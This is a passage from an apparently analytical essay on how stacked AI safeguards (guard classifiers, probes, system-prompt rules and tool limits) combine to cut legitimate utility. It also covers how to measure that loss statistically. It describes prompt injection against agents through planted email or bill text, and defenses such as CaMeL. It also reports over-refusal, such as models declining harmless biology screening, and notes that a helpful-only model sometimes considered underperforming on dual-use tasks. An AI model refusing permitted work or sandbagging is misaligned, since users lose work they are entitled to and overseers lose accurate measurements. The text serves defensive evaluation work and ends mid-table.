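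The matched prompts also show how a total can hide an interaction. The unrestricted model answered 92 of them and the full stack answered 17, a combined loss of 75. The individual losses were 31, 18, 18, 12, 7, 0 and 0, which gives an additive baseline of 86, 11 more than the combined loss. This difference is the net result of two opposite effects. Different safeguards often refused the same prompts, so the baseline overcounts by 34, but the full stack also refused 23 prompts that no safeguard refused when tested separately. A developer who compared only the totals would conclude that stacking lost fewer answers than expected and would miss those 23 new refusals.

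### Which safeguards interacted

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals mainly to the priming prompt, which changes the model's instructions, and to the perturbation aggregator. The aggregator makes four copies of the user's prompt, swaps 10% of the characters in each, and has the model respond to every copy. It then returns an answer or a refusal, whichever was more common among the responses.

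Suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen computer program. With only the priming prompt, the model may still understand the question well enough to answer. With only the aggregator, it may assume that most of the garbled copies are harmless. With both, it has to interpret a garbled question about killing under instructions to be cautious, and it may refuse most of the copies even though neither safeguard alone would have caused the refusal.

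The researchers add that the probes then examine output that the other safeguards have already altered. This conflicts with their description of the stack, in which the probes check the raw prompt before either change. If that description is right, the probes give the same result in the stack as they do alone, and cannot have caused any of the 23 refusals.

The priming prompt and the aggregator acting on each other probably caused the refusals that no safeguard produced alone. The guard model is a less likely cause, although it also checks the finished answer, which those two may have changed. When the researchers removed the guard model, the other six safeguards together still refused 82 prompts. Tested one at a time, those six had refused only 56 different prompts in total, so at least 26 refusals were new even without the guard model. Running just the priming prompt and the aggregator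 on the same prompts would test whether they are the cause.

Guard models can be sensitive to altered input too. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested guard models on 1,569 safe queries from XSTest and OR-Bench, with retrieved documents added to the prompt. Adding harmless Wikipedia text changed some verdicts. Most of these changes were to "safe", the correct verdict, but a third were from "safe" to "unsafe". A developer who tests a guard model on queries alone may therefore see a different false-refusal rate once the system adds documents.

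Counting guard blocks and model refusals separately can help developers see where refusals come from. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, note that a guard which blocks a prompt usually returns a fixed message in place of the model's answer. No response is therefore both a block and a model refusal, and developers can tell them apart by searching the stored responses for the exact message. The count shows which layer issued a refusal, but a different layer may have caused it. If a priming prompt makes the model decline, the refusal counts as the model's own, so developers still need a run without the priming prompt for comparison.

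### What independence would have predicted

Designers often estimate how many legitimate requests a stack of filters will block by assuming that its layers make mistakes independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, uses this assumption to calculate that an input filter and an output filter would together block 4.9% of legitimate requests. The calculation uses illustrative error rates, so it demonstrates the method but does not test it.

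Alotaibi and Ahmed can compare the prediction with a measurement. If their seven safeguards refused independently, the share of matched prompts that got an answer would be

0.61 × 0.74 × 0.74 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.19,

so the stack would refuse 81%. The measured 83% is barely higher, which might suggest that independence is a good guide after all.

However, this estimate counts the model's own refusals seven times. Every safeguard's rate includes the 8% of prompts that the model refuses with no safeguards. The two text filters added no refusals, yet in the calculation they remove 15% of the prompts that would otherwise get through. To count the model's refusals once, start with the 92 prompts it answers without safeguards and ask what share of those each safeguard lets through. The two text filters then drop out of the calculation, which becomes

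0.92 × 61/92 × 74/92 × 74/92 × 80/92 × 85/92 = 0.32.

If the safeguards acted independently, the stack would therefore refuse about 68%, provided that no safeguard makes the model answer any of the eight prompts it had refused. The stack refuses 15 points more than this, whereas the original estimate put the difference at 2 points. The safeguards also overlap less than the original estimate implies, because the 60% from the separate tests is 8 points below the prediction for independent safeguards rather than 21. On OR-Bench, the same correction lowers the prediction from 97% to about 92%, while the measured rate is 99.5%.

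### How far the result carries

The 83% figure comes from an unusually harsh test. Both sets of prompts sound alarming by design, and the stack includes a priming prompt that on its own made the model refuse 86% of OR-Bench. With 100 matched prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. Three repeats gave the same result, but they used the same harmless prompts each time, so they add little confidence. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested only one order of the seven safeguards and warn that a different order would make a different system.

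A repeat of the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, another model from 2023, could not confirm the interaction. Without any safeguards, that model refused half of the matched prompts and 88% of the OR-Bench prompts. The full stack refused all 500, and when a stack refuses everything, the size of the interaction has no effect on the score.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that separate tests can miss many refusals, though it is weak evidence of how many they miss in a current commercial system. The extra layers also gave users less protection in return for the lost answers than the separate tests had predicted.

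*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) found much less harm with a newer model and milder filters. The test used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as an agent that stores memories of long conversations and consults them to answer questions. Four filters guarded against false memories that an attacker might plant, though the conversations contained none. One filter searched for suspicious phrases, and another checked who had written each message. A third used the model itself to screen each message before the agent stored anything from it, and the fourth used the model to judge each memory before the agent used it.

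None of the four filters caused a detectable loss of accuracy, either alone or combined. The filter on messages added 1.5% more tokens and the filter on memories added 3.0%, and the whole stack added the sum of the two, 4.5%. But the first two filters never blocked anything, and the one on messages blocked only three of 750 messages in each run, so the filters had little chance to interact. The margins of error ranged from 2.4 to 4.6 points, so a small loss could have gone undetected.

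Accuracy also did not reflect everything the agent lost. Running alone, the memory filter withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions. In an audit of 50 withheld memories, only two were at all suspicious, and 26 were relevant to the question. Withholding those 26 turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only three cases, apparently because the agent could often answer correctly without the missing memory. Bhowmik had reported a loss of 4.4 points for this filter in an earlier version of the study, but about two-thirds of that loss arose because the filtered and unfiltered agents ran on different models.

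### Tuning the layers together

Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of the two text filters and the two probes separately, so that each would block about 1% of 805 ordinary instructions. At that setting, the middle-layer probe blocked 26% of the matched harmless prompts and 15% of the OR-Bench prompts. A threshold that blocks few everyday requests can still block many harmless requests near the boundary with harmful ones, even before any other layer is added.

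The early-layer probe shows one reason why. It scored a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers tested it on telling apart two collections of harmless text, the figure was 87%. The probe had learned to recognize the type of text more than the harm in it, so its false refusals depend on how closely a user's writing resembles its training texts.

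Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds for the whole system instead. They tried many combinations of settings for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that blocked the most misuse while keeping the complete system's false refusals within fixed limits. The classifiers could raise the unguarded model's refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use, and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench. This method accounts for interactions between the classifiers because it tests every combination with both running. The guarantee holds only for the combination tested, so the developer has to repeat the search after adding a third layer.

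### Veto or agreement

In the stacks described so far, any layer can usually block a request by itself. A developer can instead use escalation, where a first check that takes little compute passes suspicious requests to a stronger second check, and the system blocks a request only if both flag it. If two filters each wrongly flag 10% of legitimate requests, the choice of rule greatly affects how many of those requests are blocked.

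| Where the mistakes fall | Refused if either filter can block | Refused if both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| On the same requests | 10% | 10% |
| Independently | 19% | 1% |
| On different requests | 20% | 0% |

When any one filter can veto a request, false refusals accumulate if the filters make different mistakes. Those differences protect legitimate users if the filters must agree before refusing, but a harmful request then gets through if either check misses it. The first check therefore has to be very sensitive. It can be, because a false alarm at that stage uses some computing time but doesn't block the request.

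Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built such a system to guard Claude Opus 4 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first classifier sent about 10% of traffic to the second. If the first could have vetoed requests itself, the system would have refused about a tenth of them, but with the second check it refused only 0.036%. Escalation also saves money. The first classifier costs about a third as much to run as the second, so checking everything with the first and a tenth with the second costs about 43% as much as using the second on everything.

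Their final version relaxes the agreement rule. A linear probe checks every exchange and passes on the suspicious ones, and the system then combines two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Positive scores point towards harm. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3, so a high probe score can outweigh a classifier score that indicates the exchange is harmless. This could particularly affect scientists, because the researchers found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

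Another design adds flags to a running risk score and refuses only when the score gets high enough. *CivicShield* (2026) proposes seven layers of protection for government chatbots and estimates, from assumed rates for each layer, that they would refuse 7.8% of legitimate queries. The estimate would fall below 3% if a flag from a single layer only raised the risk score. The paper acknowledges that a citizen with a complicated benefits claim may still touch on several sensitive topics over 15 or more turns and collect enough points for a refusal. A fallback might still give such a user part of an answer.

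### Refusals and computing costs in production

Anthropic's published figures show how much developers can reduce refusals. The first prototype of Constitutional Classifiers refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. A later version, trained on a narrower set of rules about chemical weapons, was tested on 5,000 sampled conversations. Its refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's, or about 19 more conversations. This version also increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

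Cunningham and colleagues compared four later designs on production traffic. Costs in the table are relative to their own version of the original design.

| Design | Computing cost | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers with escalation | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe with escalation to a combined score | 3.5% | 0.050% |

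The researchers tested the last design alongside live traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025 to January 2026, and the probe escalated about 5.5% of that traffic. They compare the design's 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38%, but escalation probably explains little of that drop. Their own version of the original design refused only 0.073%, and a single classifier without escalation refused less than the final system. The clear benefit of escalation is that it reduces the computation needed.

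According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, Anthropic puts the overhead at roughly 1% of computing on Claude Opus 4 traffic. This fits the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% would be about 0.8%. OpenAI similarly uses small, fast classifiers to decide what a slower reasoning model should examine, and sometimes runs the slower check in parallel so users don't have to wait. Guards that write out their reasoning need more computing because they generate text for every decision. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a guard to skip the written reasoning, which made it 19 times faster when it handled one request at a time.

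The refusal rate of 0.05% only approximates the false-refusal rate. It includes any harmful requests that the system blocked correctly, which makes it too high, and leaves out harmless requests that Claude itself declined. It is also an average over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. If one request in a thousand concerned chemistry close to the forbidden subjects, and all the refusals fell on those requests, the system would refuse half of them and the overall rate would still be 0.05%. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in false refusals on chemistry questions.

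Models can refuse far more often in a sensitive field than on average traffic. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked three Claude models to screen biological sequences for hazards, which is itself safety work. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to engage with 37.6% of the harmless sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 with 6.6%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 with 0% after rounding.

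## Adding rules and taking away tools

A business that builds on someone else's model usually cannot retrain it, but it can write rules into the model's instructions and decide which tools the model may use. Both kinds of restriction tend to accumulate, since adding a rule after a complaint is easier than deciding which old ones to delete. Researchers have measured the effects of accumulating instructions in some detail, but they have mostly tested tool limits one at a time.

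### Following every instruction at once

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 216 writing tasks with one to ten added instructions, such as a minimum length, a number of bullet points or a forbidden word. The instructions in each task were compatible, and a program checked whether the model followed each one. The table shows how often each model followed all of them. The last column raises the model's one-instruction rate to the tenth power, which is the expected rate for ten instructions if they were independent and adding more made none of them harder to follow.

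| Model | One instruction | Five | Ten | Predicted for ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 100% | 90% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 72% | 48% | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96% | 71% | 39% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 57% | 21% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 40% | 2% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 32% | 2% | 14% |

Every prediction is too high, and four of these models scored nearly the same when they had one instruction to follow. Harada and colleagues also tried a more careful prediction, multiplying the success rates of each prompt's particular instructions measured alone, but it was still off by an average of 34 percentage points at ten instructions. When they instead used each instruction's success rate alongside nine others, the average error fell to 2 points. So the failures are close to independent, but each instruction becomes harder to follow when others are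 present. GPT-4o's success rate per instruction fell from 94% to 85%, and 0.85 to the tenth power is about 20%, close to the measured 21%.

One instruction can account for most of the decline. In a second test, the models wrote short programs under up to six style rules. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept its lines under 79 characters 99% of the time when that was the only rule, but 20% of the time with all six. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 97% to 2%. One possible cause is the license notice that another rule required, since a single overlong line is enough to fail. GPT-4o showed no such drop. It followed all six rules in 68% of its programs, which matches the product of its six separate rates.

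### Newer models and longer lists

These models are now old, but the problem persists in newer ones. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* tested 15 models in 2026 and recorded how many instructions it took before each model followed all of them less than half the time. It took seven for GPT-5.5, six for Claude Opus 4.7, four for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and three or fewer for the other twelve. GPT-5.5 followed a single instruction 98.4% of the time, so the simple power rule predicts that it would follow all seven 89% of the time, but it did so less than 50% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.7, the rule's prediction is too low. It predicts 31% for five instructions, but the model followed all five at least 50% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 followed each instruction about as often in groups of five (80.2%) as when given only one (78.9%), so its failures must have tended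 to fall in the same responses, which left more responses with none.

Asking models to plan before writing did not help. A second pass to correct mistakes, or five attempts at the same task, let models handle at most one or two more instructions. The five attempts gained about two-fifths of what they would have if they were independent, because a model tends to repeat the same mistake.

Models seem to handle added instructions far better on a different test. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, in which a model must write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. The best of 20 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 98.4% of the words when there were 100 and 68.9% when there were 500. GPT-4o included 49% and 15.4%. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) rescored the same reports and found a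 similar range at 500 words, from 6.7% to 68.9%.

In May 2026 Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents, reran the test on newer models for its blog post *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Current models reached 100% at 500 words, and GPT-5.5 stayed at about 99% up to 5,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at around 750.

Part of the gap between seven instructions and 5,000 comes from the scoring. IFScale reports the share of instructions a model follows, which is much higher than its chance of following them all. If misses were independent, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 98.4% with 100 required words would mean that only about 20% of its reports included all 100. The kind of instruction also matters. In the 15-model test, a ban on a particular word was 89% as effective among eight or more instructions as it was alone, while rules about structure,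 such as the number of paragraphs, lost effectiveness twice as fast as rules about wording.

None of these experiments used safety rules. A rule never to mention a customer's address might be similar to a forbidden word, and models might still follow it in a long list. A rule to ask before deleting anything requires the model to notice when it is about to delete something, which neither benchmark tests. The number of rules in a system prompt is therefore a poor guide to how many the model will follow.

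### Broken rules and lost work

Breaking a rule does not always reduce utility. A report in the wrong format may be useless to a user who needs a fixed format, but if the model ignores an operator's rule against discussing competitors, the customer still gets an answer. The experiments above mostly measure whether models follow rules, so their results are not direct measurements of L(S).

The effects on the underlying task are milder, and a long list of instructions does not always harm it. In the programming test, the share of programs that worked stayed fairly stable as Harada and colleagues added style rules. Most models in IFScale still wrote coherent reports when they had to include 500 words from a list. o3 and o4-mini did noticeably worse, partly because they wrote so little that about every third word had to come from the list. But in the coding experiment described earlier, Jadhav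 and colleagues found large drops in working code from some combinations of format, persona and urgency.

Models also fail feasible tasks by giving up on them. In the 15-model test, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the feasible tasks they failed, and GPT-5.5 refused 17% of its own. The Llama models and Grok 4.1 refused fewer than 1% of theirs and got the rest wrong.

As the word list grew, Arize's requests to Claude Opus 4.7 increasingly returned an error instead of a report. Arize tentatively suggests that a safety classifier reacted to certain combinations of words in the list, such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". Removing the alarming words reduced the refusals but did not end them. If Arize is right, a long list of harmless instructions made a separate safeguard more likely to block the request, and testing either the instructions or the safeguard with short prompts would have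 missed the problem.

### How tool limits work

An agent's tools let it read files, search the web, send messages or run programs. Developers limit them in several ways, and each can get in the way of legitimate work:

- An allowlist names the tools, commands or websites the agent may use and blocks everything else, including anything useful that nobody thought to list.
- Read-only access lets the agent inspect files or records without changing them. It can find a fault but cannot save the repair.
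- Blocking the internet keeps private data in and hostile web pages out, along with current documentation and software updates.
- An approval step pauses the agent until a person agrees to an action, so the task takes longer and stalls if nobody answers.
- An information-flow rule allows or denies an action according to where its data came from and where the data would go.

An example of the last kind is CaMeL, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes in detail. It uses two models to protect an agent from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other extracts information from untrusted documents but has no tools. The system labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these labels and allows or denies the call. If a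 planted sentence in an email changes the recipient of a confidential file, the policy can stop the transfer even though the model was fooled.

Protection of this kind can make ordinary work harder. The planning model writes the code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of that output, so it needs to know the format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL agents needed expanded tool descriptions to achieve reasonable utility, while unprotected agents did not. The paper describes expanding them as a modest, one-time job, but it might be a larger one for a business with hundreds of poorly documented tools.

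### The cost of one limit

Much of the evidence comes from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark in which agents handle email, banking, travel and office tasks while attackers try to hijack them. One of its defenses is a tool filter. The model reads the task and chooses the tools it will need, and the agent then runs with only those. The filter cut the attack success rate to 7.5%.

Estimates of how much the filter reduces task completion disagree. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated the results for 76 tasks. Without an attack, agents completed 69.7% with the filter and 67.1% without it, a difference of two tasks. But in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), GPT-4o completed 68.0% with the same filter, while the paper's own defense scored 79.4% and lowered completion by only about 2%. That puts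 the unprotected agent at roughly 81%, so the filter alone would lower completion by about 13 points. The filtered agents scored nearly the same in both studies, but the unprotected agents did not, perhaps because the studies used different versions of the model or the benchmark.

In the 76-task analysis, the completion rate under attack was 56.1% with the filter and 51.0% without it. Such figures understate how well agents could do, because some attacks make the task impossible. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of an agent asked to pay a bill in which the planted text has replaced the payment details.

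*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminates nearly all attacks on AgentDojo with "comparable task performance". In the more flexible *Progent* (2025), a language model writes restrictions for each task that allow only the necessary actions, and can revise them as tool results come in. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), Progent preserves utility on AgentDojo but not on another benchmark, AgentDyn. Without protection, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of AgentDyn tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash 36.7%. With Progent, both fell below 7% with no attacker involved, a loss that a developer who tested only on AgentDojo would have missed, judging the restriction harmless.

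Limits on tools can also help an agent. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written company policies into checks on tool calls. On simulated airline customer service, the checks raised the success rate, because canceling an ineligible booking fails the task and blocking the cancellation gives the agent a chance to find another solution. On retail tasks, the effect was slightly negative but not statistically significant. On AgentDojo, the checks lowered scores by up to 76 points in areas where legitimate work looks like an attack. Paying a bill is a plausible example, since the agent would send money to an account named in a document whether the bill was honest or forged.

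*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) likewise found no loss of utility from enforced rules on three benchmarks, although several of the apparent gains could be due to chance. A rule's effect on utility seems to depend less on how strict it is than on whether honest tasks require the actions it forbids.

### Two limits on one agent

No published experiment appears to have measured how many legitimate tasks an agent completes under each of two tool limits alone and then under both. A few studies come close. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* compares teams of agents with no CaMeL, with CaMeL in each agent, and with CaMeL plus limits on what the agents may send each other. This shows how much performance is lost when the limits are added to CaMeL, but the paper doesn't test the limits without CaMeL, so the interaction between the two can't be calculated. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection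 via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) combines two defenses in both orders, but they screen the text that tools return and don't change the agent's permissions.

The 76-task analysis also compares partial and complete versions of its own defense. Attacks succeeded 9.6% of the time with only an allowlist, 4.3% with only limits on the scope of each action, and 2.0% with the full set of checks. How much the defense hinders honest users is less certain, because the analysis counts any task with a blocked step as failed, even though a real agent might have found a way around the block.

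Suppose an agent has to fix a program that stopped working after an update renamed a function in a software library. The user has told it which file is faulty, so it can edit that file without searching for it. To learn the function's new name, it needs the library's documentation, which is both on the computer and online. If the agent has no internet access, it can still find the manual by searching the local files, and if it can't search local files, it can look the function up online. If it has neither tool, it can only guess the new name.

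Real work would also include other faults. In an invented set of 100 faults, 60 need no documentation, 25 need a page available both online and on the computer, 10 need a page that exists only online, and 5 need internal notes that exist only on the computer.

| Limits in force | Faults fixed | Faults left unfixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| No internet access | 90 | 10 |
| No local file search | 95 | 5 |
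| Both | 60 | 40 |

The separate losses add up to 15 faults, but the combined loss is 40. The 25 extra faults, which are the interaction, are all ones with documentation in both places, and the agent fixed them in both separate tests. The interaction would be smaller if the agent could sometimes work out the new name by running the program and reading the error messages.

Occasional mistaken blocks add to the problem. Suppose a repair takes ten steps and a safeguard has a 2% chance of wrongly blocking each one. If the blocks are independent and final, about 18% of repairs fail (1 − 0.98^10). A second way to do each step, with the same independent 2% risk, would cut the failure rate to about 0.4%, unless another restriction had already removed that option.

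Whether a block ends an agent's work depends partly on the agent. *AgentGuard* (2026) tested a guardrail for a coding agent. The guardrail prevented an abnormal action in 129 runs, and in 100 of those the agent still completed all of its legitimate work. But across the whole test, 55 runs lost some legitimate work. The paper identifies the main remaining problem as getting the agent to carry on safely after a block, because it often abandons work it could still have done.

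## Measuring the combined loss of a restricted model

To find the combined loss from a stack of restrictions, a developer has to run the system on legitimate tasks with and without the stack and compare the scores. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of tasks, and its error is often larger than the loss from one restriction.

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 tasks without a restriction and on 1,000 different tasks with it, and the model solves about 80% of them. If p is the success rate and n the number of tasks, each score has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The difference between two independent scores has twice that variance, so its standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, is

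√(2p(1 − p)/n) = √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.018,

or 1.8 percentage points. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means about 3.5 points.

A restriction with a true loss of 2 points would reach that threshold only about one time in five. If five teams each add such a restriction and run this test independently, all five will find no significant loss about one time in three. The combined loss is 10 points if the individual losses add, and more if they reinforce each other.

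Published benchmarks can be even less precise. Vellum, a software vendor, gives standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model on Terminal-Bench-Science, in which models carry out scientific investigations from the command line. If the errors are independent, two scores have to differ by about 10 to 12 points to be significantly different. The gap between Claude Fable 5.1, at 52.6%, and Fable 5, at 24.7%, is well above that, but a safeguard that lowered a model's score by 5 points would probably go unnoticed.

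### Showing that a loss is small

A result that is not significant does not show that the loss is small. Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the developer, who first states a margin, the largest acceptable loss, and then has to show that the real loss is below it. Since only losses matter here, a one-sided version is enough. The restriction passes if

measured loss + 1.645 × standard error < margin.

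Under equivalence testing, a restriction whose true loss equals the margin has only a 5% chance of passing. With 1,000 tasks per condition, even a measured loss of zero is compatible with a true loss of up to 2.9 points, so a restriction could pass at a 2-point margin only if the model happened to score higher with it. A truly harmless restriction would need about 5,000 tasks per condition to pass four times in five, and one with a true loss of 1 point would need about 20,000. Ordinary significance testing gives developers an incentive to run fewer tasks, because doing so makes them more likely to report "no significant loss", and equivalence testing removes that incentive.

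The margin should apply to the full set of restrictions. If five restrictions each have a margin of 2 points, all five can pass while the model loses 10 points in total. A loss budget sets one limit on the total loss, say 4 points, and the developer tests the model against it with every restriction in place. Giving each restriction a fifth of the budget would not be enough, because interactions between restrictions can push the total over the limit. It would also take a lot of testing, since showing that a harmless restriction lowers the score by less than 0.8 points takes about 31,000 tasks per condition.

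A budget also needs a fixed starting point. If a developer compares each release only with the one before, five releases can each lose 2 points without exceeding any limit. The developer should always compare against the unrestricted system, which is easy to run if the restrictions are filters, prompts or tool limits that can be switched off. Measuring the effect of filtered training data is harder, because it requires training a second model on the unfiltered data.

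For refusal training, developers sometimes keep a "helpful-only" version of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes one, which the company used for many of its biology and chemistry tests. It was an earlier version of the model, and Anthropic did not directly compare its performance with that of the final Mythos 5. The helpful-only version also sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on dual-use or harmful biology tasks, so results from even a model built not to refuse may understate U(none).

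### Which combinations to test

Five restrictions can be combined in 32 ways, including none and all five. Developers can learn a good deal from testing fewer combinations, but each shortcut misses some effects.

| Design | Conditions | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions, then each one alone | 6 | The individual losses |
| Full stack, then the stack without each one | 6 | How much utility returns when the developer removes one restriction |
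| Both of the above | 12 | The combined loss, and whether each restriction costs more in the stack than alone |
| Half-fraction | 16 | All ten two-way interactions, if interactions among three or more restrictions are negligible |
| Full factorial | 32 | Every interaction |

Testing each restriction alone misses the loss that occurs when two restrictions together block both ways of doing a task, such as answering from memory and searching the web. Leave-one-out testing, which starts with all the restrictions in place and removes one at a time, detects this loss because removing either restriction lets the model do the task again. But it misses overlapping losses. If two filters block the same 10 tasks, removing one recovers none of them, and a developer might conclude that neither filter does any harm.

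The 12-condition design covers both cases. If a restriction lowers the score by 2 points on its own but removing it from the stack restores 8, it must interact with another restriction in the stack. The design does not identify which one, just as the tests by Alotaibi and Ahmed could not show which combination of safeguards caused the extra refusals.

Even 12 conditions can leave a large loss unexplained. Suppose restrictions A and C each stop the model from searching the web, and B and D each remove the facts from its memory. Any one of them alone causes no loss, and removing any one from the full stack restores no performance, yet the model fails every task under the full stack. Testing all ten pairs would identify the four that cause the loss: A with B, A with D, C with B, and C with D.

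A half-fraction can include those pairs. One version tests every combination with an even number of restrictions: none, the ten pairs, and the five sets of four. The other tests the five single restrictions, the ten sets of three, and the full stack. Each version omits either the unrestricted model or the full stack, so the developer needs a 17th condition to measure the combined loss directly. A half-fraction also cannot distinguish the interaction between A and B from a joint interaction among C, D and E. This is a serious limitation when tasks have several routes, because interactions among three restrictions may then be large.

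When a model is tested on single questions rather than as an agent, filters that can only block answers reduce the number of runs needed. The developer can record which answers each filter would block and work out the effect of any combination afterwards. If two of the five restrictions are such filters, eight runs cover all 32 combinations.

Software can automate part of this testing. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) describes a library that gives attacks, defenses and measurements a common interface, so researchers can combine them without rewriting code. None of the 11 earlier libraries surveyed in the paper could test whether a defense against one risk unintentionally affects another. The library focuses on security, privacy and fairness, mostly in small models, so it does not replace a list of legitimate tasks.

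### How many tasks an interaction needs

Writing the interaction in terms of the four scores shows why it is hard to measure. Substituting L(S) = U(none) − U(S) into its definition gives

interaction = U(A) + U(B) − U(none) − U(A and B).

If the scores come from separate sets of n tasks, their errors are independent and their variances add. With a success rate near p in all four conditions, the standard error is

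√(4p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 0.8 and n = 1,000, this is 2.5 points, so an interaction has to be about 5 points to be significant. For 2 points to be significant, the standard error can be at most 2/1.96, or 1.02 points, which requires

n = 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 × (1.96/0.02)² ≈ 6,100 tasks per condition,

or about 25,000 runs in total. Even then, a true interaction of exactly 2 points would be significant only half the time, because chance is as likely to lower the measurement as to raise it. Detecting it four times in five takes about 12,500 tasks per condition.

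A full factorial design uses its runs more efficiently. It tests the interaction between A and B under all eight combinations of the other three restrictions, and the developer can average the eight results. About 770 tasks per condition then give the same precision, so the total is again about 25,000 runs, but they cover all ten pairs instead of one. The average can hide an interaction that appears only when a third restriction is present. Ten independent tests at the usual threshold would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so the developer should decide in advance which pairs matter most.

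Running the same tasks in every condition usually saves much more. Let b be the share of tasks that the model solves only without the restriction and c the share that it solves only with it. The loss is b − c, and its standard error is

√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n).

Tasks with the same result in both conditions no longer add noise. If b is 3% and c is 1%, the standard error with 1,000 tasks is 0.63 points, and the test detects the 2-point loss about nine times in ten instead of one in five.

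The same approach works for interactions. For each task, the developer adds the results under A alone and B alone, then subtracts the results under no restrictions and under both. Suppose the interaction is +1 on 4% of tasks, −1 on 2%, and zero on the rest. The average interaction is then 2 percentage points, and fewer than 600 tasks are enough to make it statistically significant.

The saving shrinks if the model often gives different answers to the same question. Suppose random variation adds 8 percentage points to both b and c, making them 11% and 9%. The loss is still 2 points, but the standard error with 1,000 tasks rises to 1.4 points, so the loss is no longer significant. Averaging several attempts at each task reduces this noise, but it doesn't make the list of tasks more representative, since five attempts at 100 tasks still cover only 100 tasks.

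### Dividing the loss among the restrictions

A developer that has measured a combined loss may want to know how much of it to attribute to each restriction. The losses that the restrictions cause individually may not add up to the total. One solution is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a group's winnings among its members. A restriction's Shapley value is the average loss it adds across all the orders in which the developer could add the restrictions.

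In the worked example from the first section, the model loses 2 tasks under restriction A alone, 3 under B alone, and 10 under both. A therefore adds 2 tasks to the loss if it comes first and 7 if it comes second, for an average of 4.5. B adds 3 or 8, for an average of 5.5. The two averages sum to the combined loss of 10, and each includes half of the interaction of 5.

Five restrictions can be added in 120 orders, but calculating their Shapley values requires testing only the 32 combinations. For restriction A, the developer finds the average loss that A adds to stacks of zero, one, two, three and four other restrictions, then averages those five numbers. The 12-condition design measures only the first and last of them. If there are no interactions among three or more restrictions, the average of those two is exactly the Shapley value. The developer can partly check that assumption because,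 if it holds, the estimates for the five restrictions sum to the combined loss. In the example where either A or C closes one route and either B or D closes the other, the estimates are all zero but the combined loss is total, so the check shows that the assumption is false.

The leave-one-out result is the relevant number for deciding whether to remove one restriction, because a restriction's Shapley value can be higher or lower than what removing it would recover. Two filters that block the same 10 requests each have a Shapley value of 5, but removing one filter recovers none of the requests. If two restrictions each close one of the only two routes to 100 tasks, each has a value of 50, but removing either one recovers all 100.

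The calculation also uses orders only for averaging, and it assumes that the result depends only on which restrictions are applied. Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that this assumption can fail for changes to a model's weights. Five such changes could be made in 120 different orders, so a developer would usually have to fix the order first and calculate the values for that order only.

### Which tasks to include

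The choice of tasks can affect the measured loss more than the design does. For example, Anthropic expected Claude Fable 5's safeguards to trigger in under 5% of sessions, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). But the rates were much higher on some of the benchmarks in Anthropic's system card and in deeplearning.ai's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, which collects outside evaluators' experiences.

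| Tasks | Share that Fable 5 refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
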